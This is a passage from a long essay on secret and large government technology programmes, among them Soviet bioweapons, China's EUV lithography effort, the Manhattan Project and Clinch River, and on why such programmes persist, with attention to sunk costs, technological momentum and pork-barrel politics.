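Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, is the source of the best-known staff figures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports his estimate of about 70,000 people in all, with about 40,000 at Biopreparat, about 15,000 at the defence ministry, about 10,000 at the agriculture ministry and the rest at other institutions.

His testimony to Congress, published by FAS, implies a lower total. He said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at Biopreparat, which had more than half of the programme's staff. If so, the programme employed fewer than 64,000 people. The Irish Times' *Bitter legacy of Soviet Union's germ warfare research* puts Biopreparat's staff at more than 25,000.

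The estimates of Biopreparat's workforce may cover different years, and it is unclear who is included. Its employees included people doing civilian work and thousands who had no official knowledge of the weapons. The evidence supports only a rough figure of tens of thousands.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In spring 1979 maintenance workers at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter on an air vent. Anthrax spores escaped and killed at least 68 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

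The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the spring as more details emerged. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city. They had held this evidence in their files for months without knowing to look for it.

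The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the case. He doubted that the spores had come from the laboratory, partly because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their explanation in the United States, and he called it plausible. He had some reason to be sceptical, because the same intelligence agencies had accused Soviet allies of spreading a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, which proved unfounded.

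Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that the victims had inhaled anthrax. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

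American analysts had been right that the anthrax came from the laboratory, but they got some details wrong. They thought later victims must have eaten contaminated meat because people kept dying for nearly two months, but inhaled anthrax can take weeks to make someone ill. Analysts also continued to disagree with Meselson about how much had escaped. He estimated a gram at most, which might have come from defensive research, while they thought it was several pounds, which would point to weapons production.

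### Defectors and inspectors

Sverdlovsk was evidence of one suspicious laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad before he defected in October 1989, described a programme that was, according to an FAS summary, ten times the size of earlier British and American estimates.

Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. Over the next fourteen months their leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times, and both men denied that the programme existed. Western experts visited several sites in January 1991. The Soviet side lied to them about what they were seeing, but the experts left more suspicious than before.

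Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia agreed to allow visits to military sites. British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities by January 1994, according to the UK Parliament, but Russian negotiators then delayed further visits by arguing over the rules and demanding access to American laboratories abroad. The talks ended in 1996. Three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

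### Finding a hidden programme

Even a large programme can go undetected. An atomic bomb programme needs unusual factories and a great deal of electricity, but a factory for biological weapons can look like one for vaccines or pesticides. Tens of thousands of people worked on the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet CISSM judges that American intelligence understood it extremely poorly until about 1980.

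Waiting for a defector can take a long time. Suppose that Biopreparat had an average of 30,000 staff in the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. Then:

*30,000 people × 15 years = 450,000 person-years for one important defection*

At that rate, a programme with 1,000 staff would last an average of 450 years before someone exposed it. A single defection is a very weak basis for an estimate, and few Soviet citizens could travel abroad. But the calculation shows why a smaller programme in a closed country might stay hidden indefinitely.

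Defectors from a compartmentalised programme also know only part of it. Soviet scientists could describe their laboratories in detail but not how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. Alibek's account of work on a biological warhead for the SS-18 long-range missile became well known, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a warhead. Inspectors can measure a fermentation tank and see whether it is too large for its supposed purpose, but a government can still claim that the tank is for defence.

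Investigators of a secret programme need several kinds of evidence. At Sverdlovsk, analysts used a report in an émigré newspaper to work out where to look in their satellite photographs, and tissue samples later showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax spores rather than eaten them.

### China's lithography programme

China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits on the most advanced computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep them out of China. Public accounts of the Chinese programme rely heavily on unnamed insiders.

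In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It nearly filled a factory floor and could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had built it by copying the company's machines, using some parts from older ones. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across China.

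China was open about wanting to make its own chips, but it kept this project secret in a way that resembles the Manhattan Project. One engineer received an identity card in a false name and found former ASML colleagues inside who were also using false names. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none would know what the others were doing.

Nearly all of this, including the prototype's existence, the target dates and the number of engineers, comes from people whom Reuters did not name, and much of it from only two of them. The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to questions. If the teams really are isolated, someone who has seen the machine may still know little about the national timetable.

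Reuters found documents supporting some of the background. Government policies offered foreign-trained chip experts signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). A team led by Lin Nan, who used to head ASML's work on light sources, had filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. These records show that China was recruiting experts and doing research, but not that the Shenzhen machine works.

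The dates are ambitious, given that ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and did not reach commercial chip production until 2019. China's 2028 target is easier because it requires only working chips, not commercial production, and because the country's engineers have a finished machine to copy. But they have struggled to obtain mirrors and lenses as precise as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

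News from 2026 suggests slow progress. In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still produced no chips. Even for older lithography machines, Chinese makers were aiming for only five a year, compared with ASML's 130. Reuters reported that China had begun producing its own version of one of these older types, but that the EUV machine remained years from production.

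In October a Shanghai start-up publicly showed a separate EUV light source, which it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the device was three to five years from mass production. It produced 15 watts, while the light sources in commercial machines produce hundreds.

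## Why programmes continue after their first reason has gone

The Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission found by the end of 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb. Most of the workers knew too little about the project to question why it continued. But the people who knew what they were building carried on too, and apparently only one scientist left because Germany had no bomb. The others may have made the mistake of continuing because so much money had already been spent, or they may have found a good new reason to finish.

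### Hughes and technological momentum

Thomas Hughes first wrote about technological momentum in 1969, to explain why the German chemical company IG Farben went into business with the Nazis. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) traces how the idea developed. During the First World War BASF, which later became part of Farben, made ammonia on a huge scale. The work left it with engineers skilled in high-pressure chemistry. After the war they looked for another use for their skills and settled on hydrogenation, which could turn coal into petrol.

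By late 1929 Farben's plant at Leuna was making 70,000 tons of petrol a year. Then the Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply the Nazi government with synthetic petrol, and Hughes argued that it did so largely to save Leuna.

Hughes argued in *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electricity, that whole systems have momentum, including the companies, government agencies and universities around the machines. By 1994 he had identified four features of a system with momentum: learned skills, enormous structures, single-purpose machines and bureaucracy. Zachary (2014), in *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes*, quotes his view that a system's mass comes especially from the people and organisations committed to it.

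Hughes thought that society shapes technological systems when they are young, but that they increasingly shape society as they mature. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how early twentieth-century London had 65 electricity companies and 70 generating stations because Parliament protected local governments' control over supply. Chicago, with different politics, had a single system with a few large stations. But once a power system is that large, factories and households organise themselves around it.

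His early wording made momentum sound irresistible. He later insisted that no system runs itself, and cited events that had slowed or redirected mature systems, such as the petrol shortages that changed car design and the Three Mile Island accident that set back nuclear power. He also counted the American nuclear weapons industry among the systems with great momentum.

Leuna is a weaker example of engineers' commitment keeping a programme going than Hughes first suggested. IG Farben's engineers wanted to keep the plant open, but they also needed someone to pay for it. Under the 1933 contract, the government guaranteed a price that covered Farben's costs and a profit. Without that guarantee, the plant might have closed.

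### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, it has become expensive to change. The American car is an example. The essay *Momentum* points out that cars led Americans to build distant suburbs and dismantle public transport, so returning to buses and trolleys would now mean rebuilding cities as well.

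Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to notice and cheap to correct. A crash programme does nearly the opposite, because it saves time by committing money before the relevant information is available.

The dilemma only partly fits the bomb, because some people foresaw its most important effect early. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was already worrying at Los Alamos in 1944 about a nuclear arms race between East and West, but he had no power to change the programme.

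The sociologist Donald MacKenzie doubted that technologies have any momentum of their own. His *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is a history of nuclear missile guidance systems, which became steadily more accurate for decades. MacKenzie interviewed the engineers and found that pursuing accuracy had been a choice, though it looked like the natural direction of progress. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pursued maximum accuracy because that was the problem it was best at solving. According to Hughes's summary of the research, other laboratories and manufacturers cared more about reliability and cost.

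MacKenzie concluded that a technical path persists partly because people expect it to. Engineers work on the accuracy of missile guidance because they believe it will keep improving, governments fund them for the same reason, and the resulting improvement confirms their belief. Progress would stop if enough of them lost that belief or if the funding ended. Makers of airliner navigation equipment had less use for extreme accuracy, so they invested in gyroscopes that were cheaper and more reliable.

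The two theories are more similar than they seem, because a large plant gives people good reason to expect that work will continue. They differ most on what to expect when the money stops. In MacKenzie's view, a programme can then collapse quickly, even if its buildings and experts are still there.

### Throwing good money after bad

*Escalation of commitment* means investing more in a failing or outdated course of action because of what has already been invested. The psychologist Barry Staw tested for it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as the financial vice president of a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division should get $10 million for research, and the other half learned that a previous executive had chosen. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had since done well and the rest that it had done badly,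 and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously funded division about $8 million to $9.5 million. Students who had not made the first choice saw the same bad figures and gave less, so a struggling division's greater need for money cannot explain the result. Staw thought people were trying to justify their own earlier decision.

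In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether people's choices are affected by a *sunk cost*, which is money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. They had a university theatre sell season tickets at three prices (the full $15, $13 or $8), assigned at random to the first 60 buyers. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used 3.3. They all held the same tickets, so the price should not have affected whether they went. In the second half, the difference was no longer reliable.

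Another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments is closer to a government programme. They asked people to imagine running a company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on developing an aircraft that radar could not detect. A competitor had just started selling a better one. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the project. When Arkes and Blumer described the same choice without the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 people (17%) said they would spend $1 million to develop the aircraft.

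The two versions of this question differ both in the money spent and in how complete the aircraft is, since it is nearly finished in the first. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated these two factors in 1993. They found that people were much more willing to continue when a project was close to completion, and that the amount already spent made little difference.

Later research supports the general effect, though it is often small. Sleesman and colleagues' meta-analysis of decades of studies, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), found that people responsible for the first decision escalate their commitment more than others. In 2014 the Many Labs project asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. They were slightly keener to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

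Experiments with real money have been less consistent. Daniel Friedman and colleagues had people search for treasure in a computer game and found only small, irregular sunk-cost effects. In Zambia, Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold households a water disinfectant and gave some a surprise discount, much as Arkes and Blumer had done at the theatre. Households that paid more were no more likely to use the disinfectant.

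None of these experiments involved a government. Officials have auditors and rivals who may notice a mistake, which should make escalation less likely than among students. But officials also have reputations to protect, and few outsiders can challenge a secret programme.

### When finishing makes sense

Continuing an expensive programme is not always an error. The rule for starting a programme also applies to finishing one, except that only the remaining cost counts. A government should finish if:

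*chance of success × value of the finished programme > cost still to be paid*

A hypothetical government rocket was supposed to cost $1 billion. The government has spent $900 million when a private company brings out a better rocket, which reduces the value of the government's to $300 million. Engineers put the chance of success at 80%. The $900 million is gone whether or not the government continues, so only the remaining $100 million counts as a cost. Finishing has an expected gain of 0.8 × $300 million − $100 million, or $140 million, so the government should go ahead, even though it would never have started if it had known about the competitor. If the rocket were now worth only $100 million, finishing would lose $20 million on average and the government should stop.

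A sunk-cost error is hard to spot from outside. Past spending is not in itself a reason to continue, but it usually reduces what remains to be paid. An official who says that the country has come too far to stop may therefore have a sound argument, that finishing is worth the remaining cost, even though the wording suggests a sunk-cost error.

The estimate of the remaining cost is the part of the calculation most likely to be wrong. In this example, the government should finish as long as that cost is below $240 million. If the remaining work is estimated at $100 million but ends up costing $250 million, as the record of overruns suggests it might, finishing will have been a mistake. A manager who keeps reporting that the work is nearly done can justify each new payment separately and still waste a great deal in total.

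A leader who cancels a programme may also lose an election or a job. Because that loss is in the future, it is rational for the leader to consider it, but it falls on the leader rather than the country.

### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He stayed until late that year, when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He then asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

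Rotblat may not have left purely for reasons of conscience. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was partly pushed out. Groves worried about French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see their former boss, a known Communist. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could avoid similar trouble by removing members who were not British, and Rotblat had refused to change his nationality. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. He wrote that he had left personal factors out of his account, but that they were not unimportant.

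These explanations are compatible, but he left eight months after the dinner, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more to him than Groves's remark. The security officers let him go on condition that he told nobody why, so his example could not influence anyone.

Rotblat later set out the reasons other scientists had given him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. His disagreement with them may have coloured his account, but Richard Feynman described himself in similar terms. In a 1981 interview quoted in Daily Excelsior's *New Questions Arise about Hiroshima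 Bomb*, Feynman said that he had failed to reconsider after Germany's defeat: "I simply didn't think, okay?"

These scientists' reasons for staying concerned the next test, the next job or the ongoing war. None seems to have stayed because of the money already spent. CERN Courier adds that the laboratory was racing to assemble the bombs, which left little time for doubts. It was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make an atomic bomb, so it could not simply replace Germany as a nuclear rival.

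### The government's reasons for finishing

Germany may never have mattered as much to the government as it did to the scientists. The engineer Arjun Makhijani points out that officials discussed possible targets in May 1943 and apparently rejected Germany, suggesting the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. The scientists he interviewed had not known this. The MAUD Committee's argument that no country would want to be without such a weapon did not depend on Germany either.

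By April 1945 the official statement of purpose no longer mentioned a German bomb. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, wrote that the weapon should help win the war sooner and save American lives and money, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons.

The financial case for finishing the bomb was strong on those terms. The project cost roughly $1.76 billion up to August 1945, and about $560 million of that was still unspent early that year. The United States was spending roughly $200 million a day on the war, so the remaining work would pay for itself if the bomb ended the war three days early.

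This calculation leaves out the main objections to continuing, which were that the bomb would kill people and that an arms race might follow. Neither objection had anything to do with sunk costs.

### Byrnes and the two billion dollars

Some officials did think about the money already spent. In March 1944, Truman warned Stimson that the War Department would be responsible for any waste Truman's committee could have prevented. A year later James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, wrote to Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no certainty of a bomb. He warned that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism", according to an article on South Asia Citizens Wire.

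Byrnes understood escalation of commitment long before psychologists named it. In his memorandum of 3 March 1945 he wrote, "Even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than concede its failure." He proposed a quick review by scientists from outside the project and suggested that the work might continue on a smaller scale. This was sensible advice, and close to what Staw's results support, which is having someone who did not make the last decision make the next one.

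Roosevelt did not order the review. Stimson recorded in his diary on 15 March that he had dealt with a similar complaint by giving the president a list of the project's scientists, which included four Nobel laureates. The list was evidence of the scientists' ability, which Byrnes had not disputed.

Byrnes was worried that the bomb would fail, but he did not write in his memorandum that the government would have to use a working bomb to justify its cost. Leo Szilard, who visited Byrnes in May 1945 to argue for restraint, provides better evidence for that idea. He recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion, and asking how the government could get more money for atomic research without showing results. Szilard opposed the bomb's use and wrote this down years afterwards, but his account fits what Byrnes had told Roosevelt.

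### Objections from Chicago

The strongest opposition came from the project's laboratory in Chicago. Its scientists had finished most of their work for the bomb, so they had more time to think about its consequences than their colleagues at Los Alamos. In June 1945 a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck sent the government a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. The committee argued that with such an attack the United States would lose the trust of other countries and start an arms race. It suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

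The Franck Report also anticipated the argument that taxpayers deserved a return on their investment. It replied that the public had accepted the cost of poison gas, which the United States kept in reserve without using it against Japan, and would understand the same policy for atomic bombs.

Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who advised the government on the bomb, replied on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Their reasons were military. A test on an empty island might fail or leave Japan's leaders unimpressed, and it would use up one of very few bombs.

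Szilard then organised a petition, and he and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated 17 July. They wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them, and even then to consider the moral responsibility involved. Groves held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman never saw it.

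Rotblat had asked whether work on the bomb should go on, but by the summer of 1945 even the project's critics were mostly asking how to use it. In a July poll of 150 Chicago scientists, only about 13% preferred not to use it in the war at all. The largest group, 46%, wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily.

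### Did the money influence the bomb's use?

Historians have argued about the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki since the 1940s. Stimson defended the bombings, saying they ended the war and avoided a costly invasion. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the main aim was to intimidate the Soviet Union. An essay on E-International Relations argues instead that work sped up in early 1945 to end the Pacific war before an invasion planned for November. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) emphasises that both Groves and Oppenheimer wanted to use the bomb.

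The historian J. Samuel Walker treats past spending as a secondary reason for the American decision to use the atomic bomb. In *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997) he lists five considerations: ending the war quickly, justifying the project's cost, impressing the Soviet Union, a lack of reasons not to use the bomb, and hatred of Japan. Barton Bernstein puts more weight on Truman inheriting Roosevelt's assumption that the government would use the bomb once it was ready. On this view, nobody made a new decision that the $2 billion already spent could have influenced.

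American leaders would probably have acted the same way if the bomb had cost $20 million, as the MAUD Committee expected. In March 1945 American aircraft killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night with ordinary firebombs, and leaders who accepted that had little reason to hold back a new weapon, whatever it cost. The money spent made it politically harder to keep the bomb in reserve, and it clearly mattered to Byrnes, one of Truman's closest advisers. But Truman had not started the project, and in Staw's experiment, people who had not made the original decision were the least inclined to put more money into an investment that had done badly.

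### The decline of 1945 and 1946

Annual spending on the Manhattan Project fell by 70%, from $939 million in 1944 to $281 million in 1946. This suggests that past spending and momentum were not driving the project, since either should have kept it large after the war.

Part of this fall in spending simply reflects the end of construction, because most of the 1944 money went on building factories that were complete by 1946. Employment is a better measure of how much the programme shrank. In August 1945 about 62,000 of the project's contractor employees were operating plants or doing research. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 38,000 contractor employees of all kinds. The operating and research workforce had therefore shrunk by at least 39% in less than a year and a half. The rest of the American military was also shrinking fast, so the bomb programme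 was not being singled out.

Sunk costs did not stop the army from closing expensive plants. It closed the thermal diffusion plant in September 1945, less than a year after the plant had opened. It shut part of Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, in the same month and most of the rest by the end of 1946, because gaseous diffusion could now do the job more cheaply. By GovAI's count, Y-12 had taken 24% of the Manhattan Project's money.

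After the war, many of the scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb returned to their universities. In mid-1947 the United States had only 13 atomic bombs. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes the research laboratory at Oak Ridge in early 1948, where the staff had an obsolete reactor and crumbling temporary buildings from the war. Some were talking of resigning, and others were about to move to a laboratory near Chicago.

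This supports MacKenzie more than Hughes. The plants and much of the expertise still existed, but the work declined when people no longer knew what they were working towards or who would pay. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, argue that Hughes's theory needs extra stages for large systems that lose support and shrink, as American streetcars and British coal did. The bomb programme is unusual because it shrank so soon and then recovered.

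The American nuclear weapons programme recovered after the government set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a permanent organisation with its own budget and a duty to supply weapons. The Soviet Union had also become a new rival, and relations with it were getting worse. The stockpile rose to 50 bombs by mid-1948 and to about 300 by mid-1950, after the first Soviet test. This was possible because two wartime plants were still running, with Hanford producing plutonium and K-25 enriching uranium. Starting again from nothing would have taken years. Later, workers and legislators who wanted to keep the programme's jobs also supported it.

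### "Technically sweet"

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the United States had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers chaired by Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a design that seemed likely to work. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. In 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting.

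J. Robert Oppenheimer explained why he had stopped opposing the hydrogen bomb at a 1954 government hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and people argue about what to do with it only after it has worked, as they had with the atomic bomb. He called the 1949 hydrogen bomb programme a "tortured thing", but said the 1951 version was so technically sweet that nobody could argue about it.

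Oppenheimer's remark matches the reason Rotblat had heard most often at Los Alamos. It differs from a sunk-cost error because the scientists were attracted by what they might achieve next. But Oppenheimer was defending himself when he made the remark, and it explains the scientists' behaviour better than the government's, since Truman had approved the hydrogen bomb more than a year before anyone found the design Oppenheimer called sweet.

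## How programmes gain and lose political support

Truman could decide to develop the hydrogen bomb without a vote, but Congress still had to pay for it. Congress funds most American programmes one year at a time, so it has to approve money for a ten-year project about ten times. Few members know much about reactors or rocket engines, but they know whether the work employs people in their districts.

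### How a wasteful programme can win a majority

When national taxes pay for a local project, most of the benefit goes to one place and taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Brian Knight's *Parochial Interests and the Centralized Provision of Local Public Goods* examined 1998 votes in Congress on transport projects and found that members were more likely to support the spending if more of it went to their own districts.

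Suppose that a programme costs $4.35 billion a year. The House of Representatives has 435 districts, so the average district pays $10 million. The managers place contracts in 218 districts, a bare majority, and each of these gains $15 million that it would not otherwise have had. A member has a local reason to vote for the programme if:

*gain to the district > the district's share of the cost*

Suppose a programme costs $4.35 billion a year, and the 435 districts of the US House of Representatives share the cost equally, so each pays $10 million. If 218 districts, a bare majority, each receive $15 million from the programme, they come out $5 million ahead and their members have a reason to vote for it. But those 218 districts receive only $3.27 billion in total, so the country loses more than $1 billion a year unless the programme is useful in some other way. If the whole $3.27 billion went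 to one district, the other 434 members would have a reason to vote no.

The gain to a district is usually much smaller than the value of its contracts, because many of the workers could find other jobs. According to an essay in The American Prospect, the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll found that small local benefits did not sway legislators' votes. A programme with one minor supplier in every state may therefore have less political protection than its managers think.

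Members of Congress can also trade votes. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*, describes how a majority of the House backed a nuclear project in Tennessee in exchange for public works in their own districts, which they feared losing if they changed sides. A project in a single state can win a majority this way, but its supporters need favours to offer.

### Six attempts at commercial technology

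The best-known study of this problem is *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991). "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that politicians steer to their own districts. The book examines six US government programmes meant to create products that private customers would buy.

| Programme | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic transport | An airliner faster than sound | Congress stopped the funding in 1971 |
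| Communications satellites | Technology for a new industry | The industry was worth billions of dollars by 1991 |
| Space shuttle | A spacecraft that would earn money from satellite launches | It flew, but the expected commercial business never appeared |
| Clinch River breeder reactor | A power station that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses | Congress ended it in 1983, unfinished |
| Photovoltaics | Electricity from sunlight | The technology improved, but there was no large industry by 1991 |
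| Synthetic fuels | Oil substitutes made from coal | The government spent about $2 billion without meeting its goals |

Cohen judged that only the satellites, out of six programmes, were worth the money, but she did not count the other five as failures just because they made no profit. She told the journalist Anne Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate Professor of Economics, UC Irvine*, that a government can reasonably pay to find out whether something works, but should change the programme if the answer is probably no. She called four of the programmes failures because the government did not do this, while photovoltaics passed the test.

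In *The Political Economy of Government Programs to Promote New Technology*, Cohen and Noll (1983) argued that new technology is rather unattractive as pork-barrel spending at first, but that once a project has begun, politicians have reasons to rush the research and start building, and to continue even when they know the result won't be worth the cost. Politicians also have a reason to redefine the goal so that commercial success matters less.

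The American Prospect's essay explains the change in terms of jobs. Cancelling a project under construction takes jobs from voters who already have them, whereas before work starts those jobs are only a possibility. Arguments about costs and benefits therefore have the most influence at the beginning, when officials know least about either. This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, and it does not depend on sunk-cost psychology, since a legislator can know that the money is gone and still want to protect the jobs.

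Nemet (2023), in *Publicly funded demonstrations*, quotes the book's conclusion that government projects will be "susceptible to performance underruns and cost overruns". Some later researchers consider this too gloomy. Hart (2017), in *Across the “Second Valley of Death”*, notes that very few forecasters expected the fall in oil prices that undermined the synthetic fuels programme, and that companies used some of the programme's technologies over the next two decades. It was too early to count those benefits in 1991, when the book was published.

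Programmes can also persist for a reason unrelated to pork-barrel spending. In *Governmental Failures in Evaluating Programs*, Glazer and Hassin (1994) point out that a programme may succeed only if companies believe it will last, because otherwise they won't invest in it.

Suppose that a technology has a 50% chance of being good. A good one is worth $100 million if companies invest, but only $20 million if they hold back for fear that the government will stop. Continuing with a bad one costs $30 million. An early test gives the right answer 80% of the time. If companies know that the government will stop after a bad test, they hold back, and its expected gain is:

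*0.5 × 0.8 × $20 million − 0.5 × 0.2 × $30 million = $5 million*

If the government can promise to continue whatever the test shows, companies invest and its expected gain is:

*0.5 × $100 million − 0.5 × $30 million = $35 million*

The promise is worth making. But after a bad test, the chance that the technology is good falls to 20%, and continuing has an expected loss of $4 million. Anyone who looked only at that moment would think the government was wasting money.

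This argument suits technologies that need a lot of private investment. It is less useful for explaining weapons or Moon rockets, because the government pays the contractors' costs and they risk little of their own money.

### Clinch River, vote by vote

The Clinch River reactor was meant to turn common uranium into plutonium fuel. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 1,000 reactors by 2000 and to run short of cheap uranium. The actual number of reactors was 103. Sokolski argues that the commission also needed a large new project because it had finished expanding its enrichment plants.

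President Nixon had doubts but wanted a high-technology success. David Freeman, one of his advisers, recalled that Nixon asked the commission's chairman at a meeting whether the reactor would be another supersonic transport. The chairman said it would not, and Nixon replied that they were going ahead anyway.

By 1975, Cohen says, electricity demand was no longer growing fast, uranium was no longer scarce and the reactor industry's boom had ended. The government kept trying to build the Clinch River breeder reactor for another eight years, and cut back other breeder research to pay for it. Contracts for the reactor went to companies all over the country. Most of the votes below come from scorecards by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that opposed the reactor, including its *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*. The last vote is from Sokolski.

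| Vote | For the reactor | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 1975 | 227 | 136 | 63% |
| House, 1977, on paying only to close the project | 246 | 162 | 60% |
| House, 1977, on limiting the government's share of overruns | 206 | 196 | 51% |
| House, July 1981 | 206 | 186 | 53% |
| Senate, December 1982 | 49 | 48 | 51% |
| Senate, 1983 | 40 | 56 | 42% |

The votes were on different questions, so they do not measure support precisely, but support seems to have fallen as the money was spent. If the jobs argument were right, it should have risen. The likely reason is that the jobs never arrived in large numbers. The League of Conservation Voters reported in 1981 that the government had spent more than $1 billion without starting construction. The estimated cost had risen from $700 million in 1970 to $3.2 billion. Industry had little to lose from the increase because Nixon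 had persuaded Congress to cap industry's share at $250 million regardless of the total cost, according to the League's 1977 scorecard.

Clinch River attracted a new purpose, as Cohen and Noll's theory would suggest. The reactor needed 6.2 tons of plutonium for its first five years, most or all of it from the nuclear weapons stockpile. The Department of Energy proposed that the reactor later return the same amount, which Sokolski regards as a plan to make it a military plant.

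The final vote went against the reactor after conservatives split. Howard Baker, the Senate majority leader, came from Tennessee and protected the project, but the conservative Heritage Foundation disliked him. Sokolski, who worked for the opponents and so may exaggerate his own part, says he used this dislike to turn Heritage against the reactor. He also mentions a Congressional Budget Office study that found a last-minute financing plan would raise costs, and a safety film showing concrete exploding when it touched liquid sodium, the reactor's coolant. Several supporters changed their votes after hearing about the film.

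Supporters had argued that cancelling the Clinch River reactor would cost as much as finishing it, but the Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* put the cost of cancellation at less than $50 million. In 1977, according to the League of Conservation Voters, the House had rejected a proposal to provide only $33 million, to close the project. The original bill offered $150 million to continue it in full, and a compromise proposal offered $75 million for design and supplies but no new construction.

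### The Space Launch System

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the large rocket for the Artemis Moon programme, had political support from the start because existing jobs depended on it. In 2010, with the space shuttle about to retire, Congress ordered NASA to build a new rocket using the shuttle's contracts, workers and factories as far as practicable. Most projects gain this kind of support only once construction is under way.

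Most of the major work on NASA's Space Launch System rocket is done in a few states. NASA manages the rocket from Alabama, tests its engines in Mississippi and launches it from Florida. Boeing assembles the main stage in Louisiana, and Northrop Grumman makes the boosters in Utah. NASA has also publicised more than a thousand suppliers in over 40 states, but if small benefits don't sway votes, the few states with large benefits probably matter more. Alabama senator Richard Shelby, a strong supporter of the rocket, chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee from 2018 to 2021.

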